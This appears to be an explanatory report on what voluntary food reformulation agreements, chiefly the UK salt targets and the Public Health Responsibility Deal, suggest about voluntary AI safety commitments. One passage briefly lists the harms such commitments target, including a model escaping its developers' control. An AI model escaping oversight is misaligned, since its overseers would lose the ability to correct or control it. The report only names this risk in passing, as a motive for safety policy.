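# Lessons from voluntary food reformulation agreements for voluntary AI safety commitments

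## What food reformulation agreements and AI safety commitments are

In a food reformulation agreement, food companies agree to change their recipes, usually to lower the salt, sugar or calories in their products, and face no legal penalty if they fail. An AI safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer to test, secure or restrict its systems, also with no legal penalty for breaking it. The best-known food programme began in Britain in 2003, so researchers have had two decades to measure what food companies did. Governments began asking AI developers for safety promises in 2023.

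Food reformulation agreements and AI safety commitments are both voluntary agreements, which are sets of targets or promises that companies accept but face no legal penalty for missing. A pledge is a single promise that a named company makes within such an agreement. A mandate is a legal requirement, such as a limit, a tax or a duty to report, enforced by penalties.

### Salt, sugar and recipes

Most of the salt people eat in rich countries is already in their food when they buy it. According to *Sodium Reduction in the Food Supply*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), more than 70% of Americans' sodium comes from processed, packaged and restaurant food. (Salt is sodium chloride, and a gram of sodium corresponds to about 2.5 grams of salt.) *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* (Magnusson and Reeve, 2015) puts the share at 75–80% for most developed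 countries and notes that bread and muffins can contain a lot of salt without tasting salty. Consumers can't remove this salt, even if they add none themselves.

Sugar is similar. Table sugar supplies only 1.9% of British adults' energy, according to *Ultra-processed food consumption and indicators of obesity in the United Kingdom population*. Free sugars, which include the sugar that manufacturers add, supply 9.9% to 15.4%, depending on how much ultra-processed food people eat, according to *Ultra-processed Food Consumption and Chronic Non-Communicable Diseases-Related Dietary Nutrient Profile in the UK*. In China, however, *Dietary Sodium Intake and Food Sources among Chinese Adults* traced 69.2% of sodium to salt that people added while cooking and only 6.0% to processed food, so reformulation would have made little difference there.

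Reformulation means changing a product's recipe, and companies that do it for health usually do it slowly. The FDA says that people seldom notice a sodium cut of about 10% and that their palates adjust to the new level. *Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes* reports that tastes shift lastingly 4 to 12 weeks after someone starts a low-sodium diet. A manufacturer can therefore make a small cut, wait for tastes to adjust, and then cut again.

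A pilot in the Tunisian city of Bizerte suggests how far bakeries can cut salt before bread stops tasting normal. Twenty-two bakeries reduced the salt in their French bread by about 10% a month for three months. In *A Successful Pilot Experiment of Salt Reduction in Tunisian Bread*, El Ati, Doggui and El Ati-Hellal (2021) asked 184 customers, who did not know about the change, to rate a slice. At a 30% cut, 79% of the tasters called the saltiness normal. At 40% only 3% did, and the bakeries stopped at 30%. Each customer tasted one slice at one stage, so the test doesn't show whether they could have told the new bread from the old. The acceptable cut also varies by product. In *Is a Consumer Perception of Salt Modification a Sensory or a Behavioural Phenomenon?*, tasters liked white bread as much with less salt, but they liked multigrain bread less after a cut of 15%.

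Companies worry about this more than the tasting results suggest they should. Marshall, Chan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 representatives of 13 Australian food manufacturers for *The food industry's role in influencing consumer demand*. One marketing executive said that if a company tells customers it has removed 30% of the sugar, "the backlash is incredible". Others preferred to lower salt without announcing it. Companies fear rivals as much as customers, since a shopper who dislikes the new soup can buy a competitor's.

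The usual cautionary example is Campbell's, the American soup company, which committed in 2006 to being an "industry leader in sodium reduction", as the trade publication Just Food reported. It cut the sodium in its Select Harvest soups from 700–800 milligrams a serving to about 480. In 2011, with soup sales weak, it announced that it would raise the level to 650, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Campbell's to add salt back into Select Harvest soups* (2011). The share price rose 1.3%, though the same announcement covered other product changes. Nobody showed that the lower salt content had caused the weak sales. In its defense, the company pointed out in *Campbell continues to provide consumers with an array of lower sodium choices* (2011) that it still sold 90 lower-sodium varieties of soup. Still, a competitor who saw this had little reason to be the first to cut salt.

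### From self-regulation to mandates

Magnusson and Reeve borrow a classification from the legal scholar Julia Black, which sorts self-regulation by the role government plays. In pure self-regulation, companies write their own rules unprompted. Self-regulation is "coerced" when companies write the rules because government has threatened a law, "sanctioned" when government formally approves the rules they wrote, and "mandated" when they write the rules under government oversight, within objectives government has set.

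Salt and sugar targets mostly fall in the middle of that range. A government can negotiate targets with industry and ask companies to sign up, as in the UK, or simply publish them, as the FDA did in 2024 when it issued draft sodium targets for 163 categories of food. Mandates, such as South Africa's legal limits on salt, are stricter than either. Magnusson and Reeve favour responsive regulation, an approach from the theorists Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite in which a government starts with encouragement, watches the results, and escalates if industry does not do enough. Their version for salt starts with voluntary targets. The next step is warning labels on products that miss the targets, along with fines for companies that do not report. The third is enforceable agreements with individual companies that lag behind, and the last is legal limits across a wide range of foods.

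Some targets are maximums, such as the limit of 710 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams that an Australian programme set for cheddar. Others are averages, usually sales-weighted ones, in which products that sell more count for more. If a company sells 90 tins of a soup with 1 gram of salt and 10 tins of a soup with half a gram, the plain average of the two recipes is 0.75 grams, but the sales-weighted average is 0.95 grams, which is much closer to what its customers eat. A company can still offset a very salty product with a popular mild one, so Magnusson and Reeve want maximums as well.

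The AI promises fall in the same middle range. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a small number of companies develop them. The promises concern serious harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or escaping its developers' control. A company typically promises to test a new model for such abilities before release, to let outsiders test it, and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out rules for testing frontier models and for what the company will do if they prove dangerous. Governments obtained promises like these in a series of agreements from 2023 to 2026. Most of the AI promises commit the company to following a procedure, rather than to meeting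 a set quantity in a product as a salt target does.

### Why a firm keeps a promise that no law enforces

Firms keep voluntary agreements partly because doing so can be profitable. Most of the theory comes from environmental economics, where such agreements multiplied in the 1990s. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, list the gains to a firm: a lighter regulatory burden, skills that its competitors have yet to learn, and a way to show customers that it behaves responsibly. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, models a monopolist whose customers cannot easily judge how clean its product is. The firm has reason to cut corners if it deals with them only once, but repeated dealings make a good reputation worth protecting.

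A food company that lowers salt so gradually that nobody notices gets no credit from the people who eat the product. Any credit or reputational pressure has to come from people who read the figures, such as health officials, campaigners, investors and supermarket buyers. One manufacturer that Marshall and colleagues interviewed described such pressure from a large retailer.

The other motive is the regulatory threat, a believable prospect that government will legislate if voluntary action falls short. In a hypothetical example, a law would cost a firm 10 million and acting voluntarily would cost it 4 million. The chance of a law is 50% if the firm waits and 10% if it acts.

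Waiting costs the firm 5 on average (50% of 10). Acting costs 4 for certain, plus a 10% chance of paying the remaining 6 if the law arrives anyway, for an average of 4.6, so the firm acts. If the initial threat of a law were 30%, waiting would cost only 3 on average, and the firm would wait. The break-even threat is 46%. In general, if the law costs *L*, voluntary action costs *c*, and the chance of a law is *p* without action and *q* with it, the firm acts when *c* + *q*(*L* − *c*) is less than *pL*.

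Small changes to the invented numbers can reverse the decision:

| Situation | Cost of acting | Cost of waiting | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of 50% | 4.6 | 5 | Acts |
| Threat of 30% | 4.6 | 3 | Waits |
| Threat of 30%, but acting earns goodwill worth 2 | 2.6 | 3 | Acts |
| Threat of 50%, but acting loses customers worth 1 | 5.6 | 5 | Waits |
| Threat of 50%, but a later law gives no credit for the 4 already spent | 5 | 5 | Could go either way |

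The example fixes the size of the promise in advance, but in real agreements the two sides bargain over it, which changes the prediction. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator and a polluter who negotiate over how much the polluter will clean up, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. (Their companion article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), became a standard reference.) They show that with a single firm there is always some agreement that suits both sides, but the amount of clean-up in it depends on how likely the law is. In the invented example, a firm facing a 30% threat would still sign an agreement, as long as it cost less than 3 and prevented the law. In this model, a weak threat therefore leads to a signed agreement that requires little. A strong enough threat can lead to the socially best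 level of clean-up, though Segerson and Miceli do not find that it always does.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action lowers the chance of a law, using experiments on voters, activists and government officials in environmental policy. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This supports the model, but it is not entirely good for the public, because a firm may be using a weak promise to avoid a strong law. *Part of the Solution* argues that food companies do this, describing reformulation as a minor concession that relieves pressure for more radical change. That is an interpretation of corporate strategy, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the experiments.

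There is also some evidence that the threat of regulation changes what firms do. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, studied seventeen toxic chemicals whose release American regulations did not then limit. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and were lower in states with higher membership of conservation groups, the study's measure of threat. The federal government had begun to make companies disclose their releases in 1987, so firms may have cut them partly to avoid embarrassment. Maxwell and colleagues also find that too strong a threat can fail. If citizens can organise very easily, firms may expect a law whatever they do, and so make no voluntary cuts.

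### Free riding and the level playing field

The threat of regulation usually applies to a whole industry, which gives each company a reason to free ride, or benefit from other companies' efforts without sharing the cost. For example, if a biscuit maker keeps its old recipe while its rivals cut enough sugar to prevent a sugar law, it avoids the law too.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two identical factories. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the factories miss the target. Under the tax, each would cut to 8 units and keep $64. If both volunteer, each cuts to 8 and keeps $96. If only one volunteers, it must cut to 6 and keeps $84, while the other still emits 10 and keeps $100.

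A factory does better by holding out if it expects the other to volunteer ($100 instead of $96), but by volunteering if it expects the other to hold out ($84 instead of $64). In the stable result, exactly one factory does all the work. This meets the target somewhat wastefully, and the free rider ends up with more money than the volunteer. If the regulator sets a harder target of 12 units, a lone volunteer ends up with $36, exactly what it would have under the tax, so it's possible that neither factory will volunteer.

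Firms that do too little are probably a bigger problem in food than in this model, which assumes that the willing firms will make up the shortfall. A baker cannot easily do that. In Bizerte, most people who tasted bread with 30% less salt found it normal, but hardly any who tasted bread with 40% less did. A willing baker who cut salt by twice as much to cover for a rival would therefore risk losing customers to that rival.

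When companies ask for a level playing field, they mean rules that bind their competitors too. In *Reformulation as an Integrated Approach of Four Disciplines*, food companies named the lack of one as a barrier to changing their recipes. A manager told Marshall and colleagues that "there's no prizes for being the healthiest" unless the whole industry takes part. Most of the companies interviewed wanted government to make Australia's health star labels compulsory, but only 13 of the 47 invited had agreed to be interviewed, and these may well have been the keener ones. In Britain, food industry witnesses asked a House of Lords committee for stronger regulation for the same reason, as Food Manufacture reported in *Government urged to 'level the playing field' with stronger regulations* (2024). Carlsberg Britvic and Danone have since backed compulsory health reporting, according to FoodNavigator's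 *Carlsberg Britvic and Danone spearhead calls for mandatory health reporting in UK* (2026).

The theory that companies act to avoid a law is compatible with a company asking for one if the law costs different firms different amounts. In the invented example, a law would cost a firm that has already spent its 4 only another 6. If the law also forces rivals to change their recipes, and the firm regains more than 6 in lost sales as a result, it should want the law. The threat of a law then works only on firms that have not yet changed their recipes.

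### Coverage, additionality, verification and backsliding

Coverage is the share of relevant companies or products that an agreement reaches. For example, Magnusson and Reeve report that companies participating in Australia's Food and Health Dialogue held more than 80% of the bread market but only 60% of the breakfast cereal market.

Additionality is the part of a company's action that would not have happened without the agreement. If a crisp maker had already planned to cut salt by 10% and then signs a pledge to do so, the additionality is zero. Measuring additionality requires a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. Making that estimate is usually the hardest part of an evaluation.

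Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether it kept its commitment, using evidence the company does not control. For example, a laboratory can verify bakers' salt commitments by buying loaves in shops and measuring their salt. Bakers who send in their own figures are self-reporting.

Backsliding means weakening, delaying or dropping a promise after making it, as Campbell's did when it put salt back into its soups. Maxwell and colleagues assume that a firm's voluntary step is binding, for instance because the firm has built it into its machinery, so the theory is of limited help here. A soup recipe isn't binding in this way. If a promise costs money every year, the firm can reconsider it every year, and a promise that made sense under a 50% threat may stop making sense once the threat has gone.

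## Salt in the UK: voluntary targets with and without a threat of law

The UK's salt programme is a case of a regulatory threat going away. From 2003 to 2010 an independent agency set salt targets and published the results, while ministers warned companies that they would legislate if too few complied. From 2011 companies had far more say over the targets, and the threat of a law had faded. Adults' average salt intake fell in the earlier years and has since levelled off. It is hard to tell whether the policy change caused the levelling off, because the two main analyses date the slowdown differently.

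### The Food Standards Agency's targets

*Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases* (Akselrod, Collins and colleagues, 2024) traces the salt programme to 1996, when 22 experts on salt and blood pressure founded a campaign group, now called Action on Salt, because the government had rejected recommendations on salt. The group lobbied supermarkets and persuaded the Food Standards Agency, a public body at arm's length from ministers, to take on the problem.

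In 2003 the agency set out to lower average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010, according to Magnusson and Reeve. In 2006, after consulting the industry, it published targets for 85 types of food. Most were for cuts of about 10–20%, and companies had four years to make them. Even this stricter version of the programme missed its main goal. By 2009 the country was not on course to reach 6 grams, and the agency issued revised targets for 2012.

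Akselrod and colleagues say that companies welcomed targets that applied to every producer, and that many feared being "named and shamed" in the press. Ministers also repeatedly threatened to make the targets compulsory. It's difficult to tell whether reputation or the threat of a law mattered more to companies.

The agency measured salt in people's urine to find out whether they were eating less of it. Diet surveys are less reliable because people forget what they ate and can't judge how much salt they added, whereas about 93% of the sodium a person eats passes into the urine. Each volunteer collects all their urine for 24 hours and takes three tablets of a marker chemical during that time. If the laboratory recovers less than 70% of the marker, the volunteer has probably missed a collection, and the sample doesn't count.

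Checks like this ruled out nearly a third of the samples in the most recent survey, which *National Diet and Nutrition Survey* (Ashford, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes. Interviewers called it the "Diet and Health Study" so that people wouldn't change what they ate for the survey.

The urine surveys measure how much salt the population eats, but not whether any company kept its promise. The agency tracked recipes through a databank of salt levels in processed foods.

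Magnusson and Reeve report that salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011, and Ashford and colleagues report a fall of about 20% in bread between 2001 and 2011. These are among the largest reductions. *Changes in the salt content of packaged foods sold in supermarkets* (Bandy, Hollowell and colleagues, 2022), which covered 47,000 foods that British households bought, found an average fall of only 7% between 2006 and 2011.

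People were also eating less salt. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) used single urine samples from a yearly health survey to estimate that daily intake fell by 0.175 grams each year from 2003 to 2007. A single sample is a poor guide to a person's daily intake, but such samples can still show a trend.

Companies can't take credit for all of this. The share of people who said they added salt at the table fell from 56.5% to 40.2% over the same four years, while the agency was running advertisements telling people to eat less salt. Some of the recipe changes may also have happened without the programme. In 2007 the cereal makers' trade body said that its members had cut salt by 38% since 1998, five years before the programme began.

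### What changed in 2011

After the 2010 election, the coalition government moved nutrition policy from the agency to the Department of Health. It made salt part of the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership launched in 2011 in which companies chose pledges and reported on their own progress. Companies that signed the salt pledge accepted the agency's existing targets for 2012, but industry had a much larger part in setting later targets.

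Critics said that the effect was quick, with many companies stopping or slowing their planned cuts and most of the non-governmental organisations leaving the deal because they thought it put industry's interests ahead of public health (Medical Xpress, 2015).

At about the same time, companies gained influence over the targets, the department took over the monitoring, and ministers stopped threatening to legislate. The agency's advertising campaign had also ended in 2009. Even if salt reduction clearly slowed after 2011, we could not tell from that which of these changes caused it.

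### Laverty and colleagues' estimate

Anthony Laverty and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how the policy change affected salt intake and health. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to data from before a policy change and another to data from after it, and tests whether the slopes differ. Their data came from 24-hour urine surveys of adults aged 19 to 64 in 2000/01, 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014. They analysed men and women separately and adjusted for age.

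| | Yearly fall in salt intake up to 2010 (g/day) | Yearly fall from 2011 to 2014 (g/day) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Women | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. On these figures, salt intake kept falling after 2011, but at little more than half the earlier pace. Laverty and colleagues report that the difference is highly significant for both sexes, although the ranges overlap.

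The researchers then estimated the harm with a microsimulation, a computer model that follows many simulated people whose ages, incomes and health resemble those of the English population. In the model, salt raises blood pressure, which leads to more heart disease and strokes, typically after five years. They ran the model first with salt intake continuing to fall at its pre-2011 pace, then with intake falling at the later, slower pace.

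The slower fall produced about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease (heart disease and stroke) and 1,500 extra cases of stomach cancer from salt eaten between 2011 and 2018. The middle half of the model's runs gave between 6,700 and 13,000 extra cardiovascular cases. Healthcare and lost work cost about £160 million. If nothing changed, the model projected another 26,000 cardiovascular cases from 2019 to 2025. The University of Stirling's *Salt rules linked to 9,900 cases of cardiovascular disease* (2019) includes the same projection.

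The estimate for deaths is much less certain. The model's central figure was 710 extra cardiovascular deaths by 2018, but in more than a quarter of its runs, the slower fall in salt intake led to fewer deaths.

### Whether the policy caused the slowdown

Only two surveys came after the change, and one of them took place in 2011, the year the deal began. Laverty and colleagues checked their result by adding yearly data from another national survey, and it hardly changed. But the extra samples had only 6 to 42 people in each age and sex group.

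Each survey also tested different people, so the data can't prove causation. Francesco Cappuccio, a specialist in cardiovascular medicine, pointed this out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, but still found the results unsurprising. The physiologist Alun Hughes called the work good quality in the same collection, but noted that the study relies on the assumption that salt intake would have kept falling along its earlier path. Hughes found this assumption plausible but wrote that it, "as a counterfactual, is impossible to verify".

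One reason to doubt a straight line is that companies may make the easiest cuts first. The nutritionist Tom Sanders argued in the same collection that salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food and because salt helps preserve food. When the government consulted food companies on new targets in 2020, some argued that they had already cut so much that there was little room to go further, according to Akselrod and colleagues.

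Laverty and colleagues had allowed for some of this. In a sensitivity analysis, they reran the calculation with a curve that flattens over time instead of the straight line. Average intake without the deal would then have been 7.0 grams a day in 2020, rather than 6.5.

| Extra cardiovascular cases | Straight-line fall | Flattening fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2018 | 9,900 | 6,100 |
| 2019 to 2025 (projected) | 26,000 | 14,000 |

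So the flattening curve lowers the estimated harm by nearly 40% up to 2018 and the projected harm after that by almost half. This only partly answers the objection, because the curve still assumes that companies could have kept cutting salt. If the easy cuts had run out by 2010, we would expect few or no extra cases.

Later evidence suggests that manufacturers could have cut more salt. Akselrod and colleagues report that when officials checked the targets for 2017, supermarkets had met 73% of the average targets for their own-label foods, while manufacturers had met about 37% of theirs. Cutting salt raises much the same problems of taste and preservation in a supermarket's own soup as in a branded one, so technical limits are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

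A more serious problem for Laverty and colleagues is the date of the slowdown. Ashford and colleagues ran the official analysis of the urine surveys from 2005/06 to 2018/19 and found one significant fall, between 2005/06 and 2008/09. After that they found no significant change, and the trend line from 2008/09 onwards is almost exactly flat. These are the five largest survey rounds in their analysis:

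| Survey | People | All adults (g/day) | Men (g/day) | Women (g/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 445 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| 2008/09 | 688 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2011/12 | 725 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 2014 | 689 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| 2018/19 | 596 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 6.8 |

(The figures are geometric means, which a few very salty diets distort less than they would an ordinary average. Ordinary averages come out nearly a gram higher.)

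If this analysis is right, intake stopped falling while the agency was still in charge and ministers were still making threats. The ordinary averages don't show a slowdown in 2011 either. Public Health England, the government's public health body at the time, reported averages of 8.8 grams in 2005/06, 8.5 in 2011 and 8.0 in 2014, so the average fell faster after 2011 than before.

The two analyses disagree partly because they start in different years. Laverty and colleagues start with the 2000/01 survey, when men averaged a high 10.5 grams, which makes the earlier decline look steeper. The official analysis omits that survey and includes the 2018/19 one, which came too late for Laverty and colleagues to use and raised the later trend.

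The surveys are too small to make either reading certain. But the evidence that salt intake levelled off is considerably stronger than the evidence that the Responsibility Deal caused the levelling off. The end of the advertising campaign in 2009 fits the official dates at least as well as the deal does. It is safer to say that the deal failed to get intake falling again.

### Recipes and choices

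The urine surveys can't show whether people ate less salt because companies changed their recipes or because people chose different foods. Gressier, Sassi and Frost (2021), in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, separated the two with food diaries. They compared what 1,334 people across the UK ate in 2008/09 with what 995 people ate in 2016/17. (Unlike the urine surveys, the diaries included children.)

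They worked with sodium density, the amount of sodium in 100 grams of everything people eat and drink. If a food makes up a share *w* of the diet and contains *n* milligrams of sodium per 100 grams, it adds *w* × *n* to the total. The effect of reformulation is then the sum of

*w*₀ × (*n*₁ − *n*₀)

over all foods that appear in both years, where 0 marks the earlier year and 1 the later one. This keeps the diet as it was in 2008/09 and changes only the recipes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bread is 10% of what people eat and its sodium drops from 500 to 400 milligrams per 100 grams. Reformulation of bread then lowers the density of the whole diet by 10 milligrams.

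The rest of the change comes from people eating more of some foods and less of others, and from products that entered or left the market between the two years.

| Source of the change | Effect on sodium density (mg per 100 g) |
|---|---|
| Changed recipes | −12.0 |
| New and discontinued products | −2.5 |
| Changes in what people chose | −1.6 |
| Total | −16.1 |

Sodium density fell from 94.8 to 78.7 milligrams, or 17%, and recipe changes account for about three quarters of the fall. Bread and other cereal products contributed most, followed by meat products. People moved towards less salty kinds of food, but within each kind they tended to pick saltier products, which partly offset that shift. Recipe changes helped richer and poorer people about equally, presumably because nobody had to do anything to benefit.

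Sodium intake in the diaries fell by 16% between 2008/09 and 2016/17, from 2,293 to 1,918 milligrams a day. This is consistent with Laverty and colleagues' finding that intake kept falling after 2011 but more slowly, because comparing only the start and end of the period can't show when the fall happened. The agency's programme covered roughly the first two of those eight years, and manufacturers may also have spent some of the later ones finishing work they had already planned.

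The 16% fall is harder to reconcile with the urine surveys, which found no fall over nearly the same years. One possible explanation is salt that people add themselves. Urine tests measure all the salt people eat, but people were not asked to record salt from the shaker in their diaries, and only some did.

People may have put some of the salt back, although the share who reported adding salt in cooking hardly changed. In the diaries, greater use of salty items in the category of sauces, soups and condiments, especially table salt, added 5.7 milligrams to sodium density, nearly half of what the recipe changes took away. Gressier and colleagues think that people compensated partly at most, but they warn that the diaries were a poor tool for measuring this.

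The food data may also have made the fall in the diaries look more recent than it was. Officials don't update the government's food composition database every year, so some cuts from before 2008 could have entered it later. Gressier and colleagues argue that this delay makes them understate reformulation. That holds for cuts made late in the period, but cuts made before 2008 and recorded later would make them overstate it. People may also have left more out of their diaries in 2016/17 than in 2008/09, though Gressier and colleagues assume they did not.

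Whatever the explanation, the diaries and the urine surveys measure different things. Companies can keep their promise to lower the salt in their recipes without the public eating less salt. A government could then judge the same result a success or a failure, depending on whether it checked only recipes or only urine.

### Targets and intake since 2014

The Responsibility Deal published new targets for foods sold in shops only once, in 2014. They covered 76 categories, and companies had until the end of 2017 to meet them. Magnusson and Reeve describe these targets as more demanding than the 2012 set, while Medical Xpress reports that they were softer than the government had first proposed, apparently because of lobbying. About 60% of manufacturers and retailers signed up within a year, but Unilever, Kellogg's and McDonald's did not.

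The deal stopped functioning after the 2015 election, according to Action on Salt, and Public Health England took over the targets. Until then the industry had reported its own progress. In 2018 Public Health England published what Just Food called the first in-depth assessment using commercial data, which showed that companies had met 52% of the average targets. They did better on the maximums, with 81% of products at or below the limit.

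Restaurants and takeaways seem to have become worse at meeting the salt targets. FoodNavigator's *New salt reduction targets for UK as progress report reveals ‘little’ improvement* (2020) reports that the share of their products within the maximum targets that applied to all sectors fell from 74% in 2017 to 61% in 2018. Officials thought the eating-out data were too limited to support overall findings, so the drop may partly reflect which products the data included.

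Governments can also backslide on a voluntary programme. The UK let its 2017 targets expire with nothing to replace them, and in 2019 Graham MacGregor, a professor of cardiovascular medicine, complained in the Science Media Centre's collection that the country had no active salt strategy. A fifth set of voluntary targets followed in 2020, for companies to meet by 2024. Public Health England's *Salt reduction targets 2024* gives their aim as an average intake of 7 grams a day. The official recommendation remained 6 grams, which the Food Standards Agency had once hoped to reach by 2010.

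Meanwhile, the salt content of food changed little. Bandy and colleagues matched the salt content listed on supermarket websites with sales figures for nearly 400 brands a year, in nine kinds of food that supply much of the salt in British diets. The sales-weighted average fell from 1.04 grams of salt per 100 grams in 2015 to 0.99 in 2020, a drop of 4.2% that was not statistically significant.

Salt in breakfast cereals fell by 16%, but in bread it fell by only 1.6%, and in ready meals, soup and pizza it rose slightly. In 2020 bread contained 0.93 grams of salt per 100 grams, above its 2017 target of 0.90 and well above its 2024 target of 0.85. Results also varied widely between companies. Among the five largest companies in each food category, the total amount of salt sold fell in 26 cases and rose in 19.

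Bandy and colleagues consider the 4.2% fall broadly in line with the earlier study's finding of a 7% fall over the five years from 2006 to 2011, so it does not prove that reformulation collapsed once the agency lost control. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods. The average recipe may have been changing slowly all along, and a few large early cuts in products such as bread and cereals may have made progress under the agency look faster.

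Explanations for the slow progress differ. Sonia Pombo of Action on Salt, quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *New research evaluates the UK’s current salt reduction programme*, blames the government for trusting companies to act without incentives or enforcement. Bandy and colleagues mention technical difficulties, customers who resist low-salt products, and a shift of attention from salt to sugar and calories. They recommend requiring large companies to report how much salt they sell, because outsiders can hardly check progress against such narrow targets with existing data.

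The industry's own figures are more favourable. FoodBev Media's *UK food manufacturers cut salt, sugar and calories by nearly a fifth* reports trade-body data showing that branded groceries contributed almost a fifth less salt than five years earlier. This contribution can fall because companies improve their recipes or because shoppers switch to supermarket brands, so the figure doesn't measure how much companies changed their food.

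It is still unclear how much the 2024 targets achieved. A monitoring report due in 2022 had not appeared by 2023, according to Action on Salt's *Benefits of Salt Reduction* (2023). In a University of Oxford model (2026), full compliance would have cut average adult intake from 6.1 to 4.9 grams a day. These figures are much lower than those from urine samples because they come from a diet survey.

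The most recent urine survey collected samples between November 2018 and May 2019. It found an average salt intake of 8.4 grams a day, 40% above the recommended maximum. The 2014 average was 8.0 grams, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey was designed to detect a fall of about half a gram, so it could easily have missed a smaller change.

A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that the next survey would start late that year and report in 2029, according to Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2026). The report would come five years after the deadline for the 2024 targets.

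## The Public Health Responsibility Deal: pledges written and reported by industry

The salt pledge was one of about forty in England's Public Health Responsibility Deal. The rest dealt with calories, fats, fruit and vegetables, labelling, alcohol, exercise and health at work. The deal's effect on salt intake is hard to determine, but how its pledges were developed and what companies did about them are much better documented. The official evaluators judged that the deal had probably prompted only about a quarter of the actions that food companies listed.

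Andrew Lansley, the health secretary who set up the deal, said it would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". The government's announcement, *Public health responsibility deal* (2011), described the pledges as "not intended to replace Government action".

### Who ran the deal

A plenary group chaired by the health secretary oversaw separate networks for food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, counted 21 plenary group members as of September 2013: 16 from industry, two from non-governmental organisations, two from government and one academic. In the alcohol network, 11 of the 15 members, including the chair, came from alcohol companies or their trade associations.

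The food network's steering group was nominally more balanced. Its chair was Susan Jebb, a professor of diet and population health at Oxford. Industry had six seats, held by three trade associations, the caterer Sodexo, PepsiCo and Tesco. Health and consumer groups had three. Cancer Research UK gave up one of these in 2012 to concentrate on alcohol, and the seat was still empty a year later. The Faculty of Public Health then announced that it was leaving too, which left the consumer association Which? as the only one of the three.

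Six other health bodies, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, had taken part in the talks on alcohol but refused to join the deal, walking out just before the launch. In a joint statement, given in the Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal*, they complained that the alcohol pledges were not specific or measurable, and that the government had not said what it would do if the pledges failed. They also said that nobody had considered the pledges they had proposed, which were not to advertise alcohol on price, not to advertise it in cinemas before films for under-18s, and to put health warnings on every product.

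Lansley answered that the deal was only one strand of policy and that it left out price competition to avoid conflicts of interest, according to The Caterer's *Health groups refuse to sign up to Government alcohol responsibility deal*. Diabetes UK and the British Heart Foundation did not sign either, as Sustain's *Children's Food Campaign 'underwhelmed' by Responsibility Deals* noted. Cancer Research UK did sign. It explained why in *The Government's Responsibility Deal* (2011) and warned that it would review its position if independent monitoring showed no benefit to health.

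### How the calorie pledge changed in drafting

Every partner signed a set of general commitments, such as encouraging people to eat more healthily, and at least one "collective" pledge on a particular subject. Each partner then wrote a delivery plan for carrying out the pledge and was supposed to report on progress each spring. The Department of Health published the plans and reports on the deal's website.

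The department published far less about how the pledges were drafted. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Panjwani and Caraher (2014) used 56 documents obtained through freedom of information requests to reconstruct how the calorie pledge was drafted. The government wanted the nation to eat 5 billion fewer calories a day, or about 100 per person, and left the food network to work out how. In September 2011 Lansley told the steering group that the point was to make the whole range of food healthier, and that adding some lower-calorie options would not be enough.

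The steering group approved a draft soon afterwards and sent it to a "wider Food Network", mainly the food and drink businesses that the government hoped would sign. Five more drafts followed before the launch in March 2012.

| Subject | Early draft | Final pledge |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Their "progress" | Their "actions" |
| Whether an action must be new | New, or a significant addition to existing work | No such requirement |
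| Size of the action | Large enough to make a significant impact | No such requirement |
| Education and information | Not mentioned | Counts as an action |
| Compulsory evidence | Numbers as well as description, including how many products had changed | A description of up to 500 words |

One change made the pledge stricter by requiring companies' actions to include measures linked to their core business. The other changes made it easier to keep. In particular, a company could now meet the pledge with work it was already doing when it signed. The steering group had discussed baseline measurements and targets for individual companies, but adopted neither.

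There is no record of who asked for the changes. Panjwani and Caraher infer industry's influence from who was consulted and who benefited. This evidence is circumstantial, but health charities seem unlikely to have asked for the numbers to be removed.

By February 2013, 29 companies had published delivery plans for the pledge. Panjwani and Caraher excluded work already under way and sorted the remaining 102 actions by type. The most common was launching new lower-calorie products (26%), followed by giving customers information (20.5%). Changing existing recipes made up 19.5%, and shrinking portions 15%. Launching a lower-calorie version of a snack doesn't reduce the calories in the original, which may stay on sale.

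Few plans named a product or an amount. Coca-Cola's plan, one of the more specific, promised to cut the calories in "several" of its leading drinks, but not Coca-Cola itself, by at least 30% by the end of 2014.

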